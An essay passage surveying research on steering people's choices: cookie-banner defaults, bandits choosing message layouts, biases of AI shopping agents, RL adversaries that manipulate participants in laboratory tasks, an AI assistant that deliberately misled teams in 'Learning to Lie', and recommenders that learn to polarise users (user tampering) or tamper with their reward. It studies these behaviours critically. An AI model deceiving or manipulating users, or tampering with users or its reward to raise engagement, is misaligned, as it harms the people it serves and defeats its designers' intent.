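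It is harder to say which of these choices reflects what people want. In a survey of 683 people who had contacted the agency, 82 per cent said they were concerned about websites collecting their data, but this general concern doesn't show what they would decide about a particular site after thinking it over. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025), another field experiment on banners, gives more direct evidence. Without manipulative design, its participants accepted all cookies more than half of the time. Hiding some options behind extra clicks pushed people strongly towards the options that were easier to reach. The two samples differ, so their percentages are not strictly comparable. But if Chilean visitors are at all similar, both defaults moved a large share of people away from what they would have chosen on a neutral banner, and the privacy-friendly default may have moved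 more of them.

### Bandits that choose the presentation

Researchers have trained adversaries in the laboratory specifically to steer people's choices. The learners that companies deploy to customers are often much simpler.

*An Efficient Bandit Algorithm for Realtime Multivariate Optimization* (Hill, Nassif and colleagues, 2017) describes how Amazon used a bandit to design a message promoting one of its services. The message had a title, an image, a list of bullet points, a button for accepting and a link for declining. With three images and two versions of each other part, there were 48 possible layouts. The bandit received a reward when the customer bought the service.

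The bandit scored each alternative and each pair of alternatives, so it could learn about a layout from others that shared some of its parts. It used Thompson sampling, which picks each option with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best, given the results so far. By the ninth day it had settled on a layout. A set of five separate bandits, one for each part of the message, settled on the same layout in three days. A bandit that treated the 48 layouts as unrelated had hardly begun to settle after twelve days. An ordinary randomised test of all 48 would have taken an estimated 66 days to detect a 5 per cent difference.

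The winning layout sold 21 per cent more than the median layout and 44 per cent more than the worst. The algorithm had only an identifier for each alternative, so this is good evidence that a live bandit can find large effects of presentation without any knowledge of psychology. It is weaker evidence that the bandit exploited biases. Hill and colleagues measured purchases but not whether customers were glad of them, and a layout can sell more because it explains the service better. A company might use the decline link for confirm shaming, but two wordings of a link can also differ in harmless ways.

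The language-learning company Duolingo uses a bandit to choose the wording of its daily practice reminders. The reward is a completed lesson, as Duolingo's *hi its duo the ai behind the meme* explains. The engineers first analysed about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days. One message, "Time for [language]", worked very well with people learning Chinese but was usually not the best choice for people learning English. Messages were especially persuasive when they were new to a learner, but became less so with repetition. An ordinary bandit would have kept sending the most successful message, so the engineers made theirs hold back any message the learner had seen recently. Within weeks, more people were completing lessons, and tens of thousands of new learners had come back.

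Whether this exploits anyone depends on the user. Many people who install a language app want it to nag them. But the fact that a message is new is no reason to practise today, and the company jokes that its reminders make people feel guilty. The bandit gets the same reward whether a user returns because the message reminded her of a goal or because she felt bad about ignoring it.

*The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (2024) reports a randomised trial that used the same mechanism with a reward that is easier to defend. Reinforcement learning adapted the daily text messages sent to people with poorly controlled diabetes, based on how each patient had responded. Over six months, the patients took their medication more reliably. Most of them would presumably approve of that result on reflection, even if some messages worked through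 a bias.

Designers can also make a learner correct for a bias, but they have to know about the bias and model it. *Contextual Bandit with Herding Effects* (2024) starts from the finding that people give higher ratings after seeing high ratings from others. Its algorithm treats this effect as a distortion in the feedback and tries to estimate what users think of the item itself.

### AI shopping agents

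The buyer may now be an AI shopping agent, which compares products for a consumer and recommends or buys one. These agents have biases too, and *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) collects measurements of them. In one benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product from the top half of the listings 77 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved similarly. The effect remained when plain text replaced the visual page. In another study, agents favoured the first offer they received so strongly that responding fast gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. These results concern models from 2025 that have since been replaced, and they show only that the biases exist.

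Affonso then simulates a market in which others learn to exploit such biases. Six sellers offer products of different quality through one platform. The platform chooses how far its ranking depends on quality and how far on sellers' payments, which products get a badge, and whether to display a decoy. Sellers choose how much to pay for prominence and how aggressively to fill their descriptions with keywords, anchors and favourable frames. The agent gives each product a score:

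U = αq − βp + B

q is quality, p is price, α and β are their weights, and B is the sum of the effects of position, badge, description and decoy. The agent picks each product with probability proportional to e^U, so a bias that adds 1 point to U multiplies a product's odds of being chosen by about 2.7. The platform and the sellers use Q-learning over 20,000 rounds. They observe what earns money but not how the agent computes its score.

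The outcome for consumers is their surplus, the quality of the chosen product minus its price, averaged over 100 runs.

| Who learns | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

Sellers' tricks help consumers as long as the platform ranks by quality. Better products have higher margins in this market, so their sellers can afford more persuasive descriptions, which push the agent towards those products. Once the platform learns to rank by payment, the seller of a poor product can buy the top position, and the worst seller's win rate rises from 5.5 to 18.6 per cent. This can happen without any agreement, so Affonso doubts that competition law, which focuses on coordination, would apply.

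Position bias causes most of the harm. Consumers lose 29.4 per cent when it is the agent's only bias. When the agent is susceptible only to descriptions, they end up better off, and when it is susceptible only to decoys, almost nothing changes. Affonso also ran 82 variants of the simulation, including some with different learning algorithms and settings, and the harm disappeared only when the agent had no biases. Removing the biases tests whether the harm depends on them, which is easy to do in a simulation but rarely done in field studies of human users.

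The size of the harm is less certain than its direction. The simulated agent is the formula above, fitted to measurements of real models, and its position effects are 8 to 10 times as large as the variation in quality and price. It also never changes, whereas a developer would have a reason to retrain an agent that kept buying poor products.

Affonso argues that AI agents are nevertheless easier to exploit than people, because one agent responds in much the same way across millions of purchases. On the sign-up page, the company had to find the passive 5 per cent of visitors. If most visitors sent the same agent, and that agent kept preselected plans, even a plain bandit would learn to preselect premium. Correcting the agent would also protect all its users at once.

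## Experiments in which trained systems steered people's choices

In the experiments with displayed ratings and consent banners, researchers decided what each person saw. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) instead let a reinforcement-learning system decide, and rewarded it whenever people did what the researchers had chosen in advance. They call such a system an adversary and tested it on people in three tasks.

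### Training against a model of people

Reinforcement learning needs far more trials than volunteers can supply. Dezfouli and colleagues trained their adversaries for hundreds of thousands of steps, whereas a person in their simplest task makes 100 choices. So they trained the adversary on a stand-in for people:

1. They took records of people doing the task in its ordinary form, with no adversary, and fitted a recurrent neural network to them. Such a network reads events one at a time and keeps a running summary of them, called its internal state. After each choice and its outcome, the network updates the state and gives a probability for every choice the person could make next.
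2. They froze the network and let the adversary practise on it. The adversary decided what the network would experience next and received a reward when the network made the intended choice. An early move could affect many later choices, so the adversary learned to maximise its total reward over the whole task.
3. They put the trained adversary in front of new people. In two of the three tasks, the network followed each person's choices and kept its state up to date, and the adversary used that state to decide its next move.

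The first step needs only records of ordinary behaviour, which any large website has, so a company could train a policy for steering its customers without experimenting on them first. However, an adversary may drive people into situations that the records hardly cover, where the network's predictions could be poor. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small, with 3 to 10 units each, to limit this problem.

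### Two options with equal rewards

In the first task, a person chooses between two squares on a screen 100 times. A smiling face means the choice earned a cent, and a sad face means it earned nothing. Before each choice, the adversary decides whether each square would pay. The adversary earns its own reward when the person picks one particular square, the target. It cannot simply make the target pay more, because it has to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square.

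The network learned from the choices of 484 people, taken from Dan and Loewenstein (2019), *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, which announced a competition built on the same task. Another 157 people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, then faced the adversary. They chose the target on 70 per cent of trials, compared with about 50 per cent expected without steering. The adversary had reached 76.4 per cent against the network itself. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people who supplied the training data may have differed from those who faced the adversary.

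People saw the outcome only for the square they picked. A reward on the other square counted towards its quota of 25 but had no effect on someone who was not looking there. Dezfouli and colleagues call this "burning" a reward, and their simulated games show how the adversary did it:

- It first paid out on the target several times in a row. Once the next choice was very likely to be the target again, it assigned rewards to the other square, where they would probably go unseen.
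- It then paid on the target only now and then, which was enough to keep the person there and saved rewards for later.
- If the person tried the other square, it paid more often on the target for a while, until she came back.
- Some simulated players tended to return to the target straight after an unrewarded try of the other square. The adversary put a reward on the other square on exactly that next trial, just after they had left it.

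A calculation with invented numbers shows how far this can distort what a person sees. Each square carries a reward on exactly 25 of the 100 trials. Suppose she picks the target 70 times and the other square 30 times. The adversary places each target reward on a trial where she has a 90 per cent chance of picking the target, and each reward for the other square on a trial where she has only a 10 per cent chance of picking it. She can expect to collect 22 or 23 rewards from the target, or about one for every three choices, and two or three from the other square, or about one for every twelve.

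Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against 1,000 simulated Q-learners, which keep a running estimate of each square's reward. This adversary used a different strategy, giving the target a few early rewards and the other square none, which kept the chance of a target choice at 70 to 80 per cent. Towards the end it used up the other square's rewards, and it offset any of these that the learner received by rewarding the target more often. The table shows the results when the researchers swapped the two adversaries.

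| Adversary trained on | Target choices by a model of Q-learners | Target choices by a model of people |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 73.8% | 58.1% |
| People | 55.2% | 76.4% |

All four figures come from simulations, so the 58.1 per cent is only a prediction about people. Each adversary lost most of its effectiveness against a different kind of learner from its target, so its policy must have depended on how that target learns.

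### Lapses of attention and misplaced trust

The second task is a go/no-go task. A person sees 350 shapes one after another and must press the space bar for the common shape but not for the rare one, which makes up a tenth of the total. The adversary decides when the rare shapes appear and is rewarded for each mistake the person makes. In this task it receives no information about the individual, so it has to learn one strategy for everybody.

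The 139 people who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 among people who saw the shapes in random order. The adversary placed more of the rare shapes late in the task, when people were more likely to make mistakes, but spread them out. A dense cluster at the end would probably have made people more alert. The difference of 2.2 errors is statistically clear but small, and the comparison is not strict because the people who saw the random order had taken part earlier, to supply the network's training data. Dezfouli and colleagues also excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors.

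The third task is a trust game with ten rounds. In each round a person, the investor, receives 20 units worth a cent each and chooses how many to give to a partner, the trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee decides how much to send back. The adversary played the trustee and could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent.

One version of the adversary was trained to maximise the number of units it kept over all ten rounds. A system that considered only the current round would never return anything, since each repayment reduces its reward in that round. But in earlier games with a trustee that repaid at random, investors had usually given more after a generous repayment. The adversary therefore repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If an early investment was very low, it could send back as much as 75 per cent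 of what it received. An investor who gave 4 units would then get back 9 of the 12 that reached the trustee and finish the round with 25. Against 209 human investors, the adversary earned significantly more than the random trustee had.

The researchers trained a second version for fairness, changing only the reward and keeping the same network and training method. It received no reward until the last round, when it was penalised by the difference between the two players' total earnings. If a person invested 10 units, it returned about 30 per cent of the tripled sum, which left both players with around 20. It also repaid generously in early rounds when investments were low, because below 5 units the investor comes out ahead whatever the trustee does. Among 155 people, it produced a smaller earnings gap than either the random trustee or the profit-maximising version.

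### The choice engineering competition

Dan and Loewenstein set up their competition to test whether mathematical models of choice steer people better than psychological intuition does. Entrants had to bias people towards one of two options over 100 trials, again with exactly 25 rewards for each option. In the static track, entrants fixed the reward schedule in advance. In the dynamic track, they submitted a program that could respond to the person's choices.

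There are about 6 × 10^46 possible static schedules, too many to test on people, so researchers need a model to narrow them down. Dan and Loewenstein first illustrated this with a simulated Q-learner. A simple schedule based on first impressions, with all the target's rewards at the start and all the others at the end, produced a bias of 55 per cent. A schedule optimised for Q-learning reached 64 per cent, and a dynamic one 70 per cent. But a static schedule optimised for a different model, CATIE, produced only 53 per cent, less than the simple schedule.

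More than 3,000 people took part on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The organisers chose which of the entered steering schedules to test further using successive rejects, a bandit method that drops the worst options and gives more trials to the rest.

*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025), written by the competition's organisers, reports that the model-based approach was the most successful. The winning schedule used CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration), a model that combines several habits of choice. This schedule significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning and those based on intuition alone, according to *Beyond intuition* (2025), Hebrew University's press release on the results.

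Another paper on the same competition, *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025), reports a different winner, a dynamic program called RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick"). Two of the three authors had entered it. People chose its target on 69.8 per cent of trials, more than under any other entry in either track. Its designers started from the idea that people like to feel they have found a pattern, and the program contains no fitted model of choice.

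Under RaCaS, a participant who keeps clicking on the target gets a reward on every second click at first, then on every third, then every fourth, then every fifth. If she tries the other option, this pattern stops until she has settled on the target again. The program assigns the other option's rewards to trials on which the target also gives a reward, because she is unlikely to choose the other option then, and saves any that remain for the end. Its designers used intuition to reach much the same strategy that Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary had learned by trial and error.

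The two papers are compatible if the organisers' claim concerns the static track, which was the subject of a preprint they published in 2023. The differences that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report imply that the best static schedule reached about 65 per cent. Even in that track, mathematical models had only a slight advantage over intuition. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the entrants, reports that the entrant's own intuitive schedule reached roughly 64 per cent and did not differ significantly from the winner. The competition therefore supports the claim that models can steer people at least as well as most intuitions, but not that they always do better. Responding to the individual seems to have mattered as much as whether a schedule came from a model or from intuition.

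A small experiment on teams gives more support to models learned from data. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an AI assistant behaved normally for ten rounds of a group task, then used a model of how people behave to try to worsen the team's decisions for the next fifteen. When the assistant used a model learned from data, the scores of 13 teams fell significantly below the level projected from their first ten rounds. Scores also fell below the projection in 12 other teams, where the assistant used a model taken from cognitive theory, but that drop could have been due to chance. A separate group of teams with an honest assistant would have been a stronger comparison than the projection.

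### Biases or misleading evidence

Dezfouli and colleagues describe the tendencies in their network as implicit generalisations of named biases such as anchoring, but leave it to future research to work out how the two are connected. The connection probably differs from task to task.

In the task with two squares, participants who knew the whole reward schedule would have kept switching between the squares and collected far more, so their actual choices departed from their considered judgement. But they did not necessarily reason badly, because the adversary controlled which rewards they saw, and in their experience the target did give rewards more often. About three-quarters of the rewards that people found under RaCaS were on the target side, although each side had 25 rewards. The adversary built for a simulated Q-learner, which has no human psychology, steered it just as far. Selective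 evidence can therefore mislead a sensible learner too, although people's particular habits determined which tactics worked on them.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues argue that people also value regularity for its own sake. People who faced RaCaS earned about 25 cents on average, no more than they would have expected from choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly earned 28 cents, and the rest 24.6. This fits an attraction to patterns, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot distinguish this attraction from a desire for control or a dislike of risk. An experiment could tell them apart by keeping the observed payoffs the same and varying only whether they follow a pattern.

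Errors are easier to identify in the go/no-go task, since someone who presses the bar for the wrong shape did not mean to. It is harder to say whether people made an error in the trust game. Giving more to a partner who has repaid generously is reasonable with most partners, and the adversary profited because it behaved differently from them.

Participants wanted to earn money (or avoid mistakes) throughout, so none of these results amounts to an induced preference shift. In the two tasks with money, their beliefs about which choice would earn it changed.

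### From a laboratory task to a service

Dezfouli and colleagues fixed the number of rewards on each square, so an adversary could not improve the target and could earn its own reward only by making it look better. A shop's learning system, by contrast, can increase sales by finding products that people like, so how much it steers them will depend on which method earns it more reward. The experiments therefore show that RL can find a way to steer people when earning the reward requires it, but they do not measure how often a system rewarded for clicks or purchases will do so.

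The stakes were also tiny. Participants received 40 cents for taking part and a cent for each reward, so under RaCaS, earnings from evenly divided and one-sided choices differed by about 3 cents. People might explore their options more if they stood to lose larger sums. They could also compare prices or ask a friend, which the task didn't allow. On the other hand, a service has months to learn about its users instead of 100 trials, and has much more information about them than their last choice. Simulated recommenders that polarise their users, and conversational agents tested on people, come closer to those conditions.

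Shani-Narkiss and colleagues contrast their result with the poor record of nudges outside the laboratory. They cite a meta-analysis that corrected for publication bias and estimated the average effect of a nudge at 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 1.16 for RaCaS. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the average covers very different interventions, most of them weaker than the pre-ticked box in a consent banner. RaCaS also responds to every choice a person makes, unlike a leaflet that everyone receives once.

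### Predicting who is susceptible

If some people are much easier to steer than others, an auditor might be able to spot steering in the records of their behaviour. In *Attractor Inversion*, listed by the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, George, Iyer and colleagues propose a way to do this. They fit a recurrent network with only four units to people's choices and look for its fixed points. A fixed point is the value at which the network's preference settles if the same event keeps happening, such as a person picking one option and getting nothing.

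For that event, the fixed point moved from −0.24 in ordinary play to +1.11 under an adversary. If these figures are log-odds, as the units suggest, the preference for one of the options rose from about 44 to 75 per cent. That would fit people who stay with an option even when it goes unrewarded. ICML lists the work twice, with abstracts that draw different conclusions. According to one, adversaries reshape the "entire attractor landscape" of human decisions. In the other, George and colleagues report that only the fixed points for unrewarded choices shifted significantly in the two-option task. The second claim is narrower and more believable.

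They also report that people's baseline fixed points predict their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60, and that 36 per cent of people are resistant. That would be useful to an auditor, but some of the correlation may be an artefact. Suppose an adversary brings everybody to about +1, wherever they started. Someone who starts at −2 then moves by 3, and someone who starts at 0 moves by only 1. If susceptibility means the size of the move, the starting point will predict it almost perfectly, even if nobody was better at resisting. The reported slope of −0.86 is close to the −1 this explanation would give.

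Neither abstract gives the source of its data, but the two tasks match two of those that Dezfouli and colleagues used, and their data are public. If George and colleagues reanalysed those data, the ordinary and steered choices came from different people, so an individual's susceptibility would have to be estimated indirectly, for example by simulation. A direct test would be to measure people in ordinary play, predict who will resist an adversary, and only then expose them to one.

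The proposed audit fits the small network to each user's behaviour log, extracts the fixed point for unrewarded choices and flags users whose value drifts outside the natural range. This drift need not come from steering, since a user's habits also change when the service improves or she changes jobs. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the audit would also flag 10,000 users of a service with a million users even if the service steered nobody. Comparing randomly chosen groups of users under different versions of the service would deal with both problems better than examining users one at a time. It would require the company's cooperation, because the company holds the logs and decides who sees which version.

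## User tampering: changing the user as a means to reward

The adversaries in the laboratory tasks steered people's choices without changing their preferences. A recommender that serves the same users every day might also increase its reward by changing what they want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell popularized this argument in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping AI under human control. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) named the behaviour, defined it formally and simulated a recommender that learns it.

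### Russell's argument

Russell considers an algorithm that picks posts for a social media feed to get as many clicks as possible. It could learn what people like and show them that, but Russell says a better way to get clicks is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" (quoted at the start of the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing …*). He thinks people with extreme political views click more predictably, so the algorithm learns to make people more extreme. In an extract in Murray's *Algorithms That Change Us*, Russell says that such algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent" but directly influence billions of people.

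The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The system's reward is engagement, such as clicks.
2. The system's recommendations change what users want.
3. Users with some preferences bring in more engagement than users with others.
4. The system plans far enough ahead, and tries enough different things, to find this out.
5. So it learns to move users towards the preferences that bring in more engagement.

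The premise about reward describes current practice, which a company can change. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes Facebook's feed ranking responding to volunteers' feedback over several months, though only in an experiment. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that the algorithm behind X's main feed wrongly treats outrage as interest, as one would expect if it learns mainly from people's reactions.

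There is some evidence that feeds change people. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a week-long field experiment on X during the American election campaign. The researchers moved posts expressing partisan animosity up or down in people's feeds, which altered how participants felt about the other party. But feelings about opponents are different from tastes in content. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, call the evidence for those three ideas mixed. The forum discussion's original poster adds that a recommender may only be giving people information. For example, someone who discovers a new YouTube channel and then watches all its videos may have wanted such a channel all along.

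Russell's claim about predictability is incomplete, because a user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but gives the system no reward. Once a system knows a user well, its click rate is the chance that she clicks on her favourite kind of article. Suppose she clicks on 30 per cent of the left-wing articles she is shown, 25 per cent of the centrist ones and 10 per cent of the right-wing ones. If the last two rates both fall to 5 per cent, she has become more partisan and easier to predict, but she clicks no more often. Predictability does help a system that is still learning her preferences, since it needs fewer trial recommendations. Otherwise, changing her preferences increases the system's reward only if it raises the highest of the three rates.

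The forum discussion concentrates on whether today's systems could find such a strategy. The objection is that random noise would hide any gain from changing people, and that showing them what they already like would gain more. An invented example suggests that the second point is stronger. Suppose that showing a user ten articles she does not much like raises her click rate from 10 to 10.1 per cent over the next 100 recommendations. That gains a tenth of a click, while chance alone typically moves her total by 3 clicks. Yet a comparison of two groups of 7,200 users could detect the gain at the two-standard-error threshold, and large platforms have far more users than that. But if the ten articles have a click rate of 5 per cent instead of 10, showing them loses half a click, five times the gain. The change in her preferences would have to last for more than 500 recommendations to produce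 a net gain.

A system must also be able to credit those later clicks to the earlier articles, which an ordinary bandit cannot do. One participant in the forum discussion points out that Facebook has experimented with deep reinforcement learning (RL with a large neural network) for its notifications, but is unsure whether the system needed to plan ahead.

Even if all four premises hold, a system might show extreme content for a simpler reason. A commenter in the same forum discussion observes that extreme political content also gets immediate clicks, so training might select the same system whether or not the content changed anybody's preferences. Those preferences could still shift, but as a by-product. Telling these cases apart requires asking what the system would have learned if its recommendations had no effect on preferences, which is the comparison Kasirzadeh and Evans use.

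### The path from a recommendation to a later reward

Kasirzadeh and Evans first model a recommender as a Markov decision process. The state is a record of recent recommendations and clicks, the action is the next article to recommend, and the reward depends on how the record changes. They then show that this state leaves out why a user clicked. In their example, two students, Alice and Bob, have seen the same three articles about student politics and clicked on all of them. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

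So they add a variable, θ (theta), for the interests that the system cannot observe. The result is a causal influence diagram, in which squares stand for decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from one variable to another means that the first can affect the second. A dashed arrow into a decision shows what the system knows when it decides. Three groups of solid arrows matter here:

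- The present record, the article shown and the user's present interests affect the next record.
- The present and next records determine the reward for that article.
- The article shown can affect the user's later interests.

In the diagram, A is an article, S a record, R a reward and θ the user's interests. The designers want the system to earn its reward along the path A₁ → S₂ → R₁, where it shows an article, the user clicks, and the reward follows. The diagram also contains the path A₁ → θ₂ → S₃ → R₂, where the first article changes the user's interests, which affect whether she clicks on the second article. A system that counts only the next reward gains nothing from this path, because it ends at the second reward.

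A variable on such a path can carry an instrumental control incentive, a term from Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*. Their definition covers a single decision, which may be the choice of a whole policy. Let U be the total reward and X the variable in question, here the user's opinions. X carries the incentive if, for every optimal policy and some alternative decision d,

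E[U with X as d would have made it] ≠ E[U]

where E is the expected value, given what the system knows when it decides. Everything except X, and whatever follows from X, stays as the actual decision made it.

Suppose a system shows a user one article today and one tomorrow. She has a 10 per cent chance of clicking on a political article today and a 30 per cent chance of clicking on a neutral one. The political article strengthens her opinions, which raises her chance of clicking tomorrow from 40 to 70 per cent. Showing the political article brings an expected 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 clicks, and the neutral one 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, so the political article is optimal. If the system showed the political article but her opinions stayed as the neutral one would have left them, the expected total would be 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. This differs from 0.8, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on her opinions.

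Now let the neutral article's click rate today be 50 per cent. Showing it brings 0.9 clicks in total and becomes the better choice, so the optimal policy leaves her opinions alone. But the incentive to change them remains, because the system would get 1.2 clicks if it could show the neutral article today and also strengthen her opinions. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes the incentive as capturing what an agent "wants" to influence. The quotation marks are needed because the definition concerns rewards, not desires.

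Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on a variable exactly when a path runs from the decision through that variable to a reward, which makes the check easy. A missing path rules out a goal of influencing the variable. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) explains that an arrow means only that one variable can depend on another, so finding a path does not prove that the goal exists. Finding out how strongly articles affect opinions, and how much opinions affect clicks, requires measurement.

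### Learnable tampering and exploited tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans define two stages of user tampering, learnable and learned. Tampering is learnable if the recommender has an "instrumental goal" to affect the user's hidden interests at some point. This requires that the system can change those interests and that the change increases its expected reward. Even then, the system may never learn to tamper, for example because it explores too little.

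The second definition compares the policy the system learned, π, with the policy π′ that the same learning process would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. The system exploits user tampering if π and π′ recommend different things in at least one state. The dependence condition for bias exploitation similarly compares a learned policy with the one that would have emerged if people had responded differently.

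This definition also covers changes that the user wants. For example, a listener might sign up for a music course to learn to enjoy jazz. At first she finishes 20 per cent of the jazz tracks she hears and 50 per cent of the pop songs. Each jazz track raises her chance of finishing the next one by 10 percentage points, up to 80 per cent. Over 30 tracks, she would finish 15 if the system played only pop and about 22 if it played only jazz, so a system rewarded for finished tracks learns to play jazz from the start. If jazz had no effect on her taste, the system would learn to play pop. Its policy therefore exploits user tampering under the definition, although it is doing what she asked for. Kasirzadeh and Evans refer to manipulating users in their informal description, but their formal definition has no term for consent or for whether a change is good.

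The definition also covers systems that do not plan. Suppose that a single jazz track raises another listener's chance of finishing the next jazz track from 20 to 60 per cent, while her chance of finishing a pop track stays at 50. A myopic system plays her pop, apart from an occasional random experiment. After one such experiment with jazz, it continues with jazz, which now brings the higher immediate reward. In the world where tastes stay fixed, it would return to pop. Because the two policies differ in that state, the myopic system counts as exploiting tampering, even though it only followed a change that it caused by accident. Restricting the comparison to the recommendations that cause the change would exclude this case but not the jazz course, which requires a judgement about the change itself.

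Requiring only one differing state creates a practical difficulty too, because two training runs in the same world can produce different behavior in a state that rarely came up in either. A researcher would need to compare several runs and look at states that users actually reach. The comparison world also exists only in simulation, since nobody can make real people's tastes immune to what they read.

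### Tampering with the user or with the reward

Russell's example looks like a case of reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that assigns its reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues treat it as one, writing that if social media algorithms do influence users' emotions to get more likes, then present-day algorithms already tamper with their reward process.

Their main example of the problem is a small grid world containing rocks and diamonds, where the designers want the agent to take diamonds to a goal area. Two squares control the agent's reward for each kind of object, and stepping on one switches that reward between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises its observed reward sets both values to +1 and then collects rocks as well as diamonds, even though the rocks are no more useful to anyone than before.

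Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that user tampering is a form of transition tampering. When a recommender changes a user's opinions, the reward function stays the same, because a click is worth 1 both before and after the change. But the chance that a given article leads to a click changes, and that chance is part of the transition probabilities.

The distinction matters because most of the remedies that Everitt, Hutter and colleagues propose protect the reward function. One remedy is to have the agent evaluate future outcomes with its current reward function. In the grid world, under certain assumptions, the agent then gains nothing by rewriting its future reward function. A recommender's reward function stays the same, at one point per click, so this remedy does not remove its incentive to polarise users.

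Two other remedies try to make the agent's learning about its objective independent of its actions. In direct learning, the agent treats the user's true objective as a fixed unknown and the user's feedback as evidence about it. In the counterfactual approach, the agent pursues the objective that the user would have given it if it had followed a known safe policy. Both assume that the hidden objective does not directly affect what happens next in the environment. So does the version of the first remedy in which the agent considers how its future self will be scored. Kasirzadeh and Evans reply that this assumption cannot hold for a recommender. Its state is a record of clicks, and clicks depend on the user's interests; if they didn't, the recommender could not learn about those interests from them. The interests are also not fixed, because recommendations can change them.

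Another version of the first remedy, which ignores future changes to the scoring, does not need this assumption. Kasirzadeh and Evans think that for a recommender this would mean rewarding the engagement that a fixed model of the user predicts, but the system would then miss changes in the user's interests that came about on their own.

They also suggest dividing the recommender into parts that represent different interests, such as those of readers, writers and society at large, and using RL for every part except the one that represents the reader. This removes long-term planning about the reader's engagement. But a part that plans how to increase a publisher's readership might still gain from giving readers a taste for that publisher, so the arrangement could just move the problem to another part of the recommender.

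Whether the user is part of the reward process depends partly on how one defines that process. If the intended task is to provide useful content, then clicks are a way of measuring usefulness, and changing the user corrupts the measurement, which supports calling it reward tampering. For an engineer, it is more useful to describe the user as outside the reward process, because that shows why protecting the scoring rule will not help.

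### A simulated recommender

To test whether a learner would find the strategy, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that shows a user 30 political articles, one after another. Each comes from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and the reward is 1 for a click. Five kinds of user start with different chances of clicking:

| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
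|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

The simulation includes a rule for polarisation. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, her chance of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that is above 1 on average. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users, up to a ceiling of 75 per cent, while centrists don't change. The system is given only the number of articles it has shown from each source and the number the user clicked on, not the rule or the type of user.

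Kasirzadeh and Evans used ordinary Q-learning, with a discount factor of 0.999, because it provably converges on the best policy. Deep Q-learning, which industrial systems are more likely to use, could have settled on a harmless policy even when tampering with users would have earned more reward.

The system learned a policy with three phases. For users on the left, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session showing centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed what type of user they were. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse for users on the right. Centrists, whom it could not polarise, got articles that suited their original preferences. The same phases appeared with kinds of user that were not in the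 training data, and again when the researchers retrained the system several times.

Kasirzadeh and Evans infer exploitation from this pattern and do not report training the comparison policy in their definition. The inference seems safe in such a simple environment, because if right-wing articles had no effect on a left-wing user, showing her a long run of them after identifying her as left-wing would only lose clicks.

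The strategy's gain depends on the polarisation factor, which the published description specifies only as above 1 on average. If the system has already identified a strong left user and shows her only left-wing articles, it can expect 12 clicks from 30 recommendations. With a constant factor of 1.1, seven right-wing articles raise her click rate to its maximum, and the expected total rises to about 18. With a factor of 1.02, even one right-wing article lowers the expected total. The strategy starts to increase clicks at a factor of about 1.026. With 300 recommendations instead of 30, a factor of about 1.003 would be enough.

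### A cruder policy with similar reward

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared their system with a much simpler one. The simpler system recommends the first ten articles at random, then always picks the source with the best average so far. It earned similar rewards even though it does no planning.

They see this as a further reason for concern. The learner repeatedly learned the tampering policy even though a policy that did not deliberately polarise anyone performed about as well. We should expect this of a reward-maximiser, because it selects the better policy however small the margin. But the result also suggests that, in this simulation, a company that ruled out planned tampering would lose little engagement.

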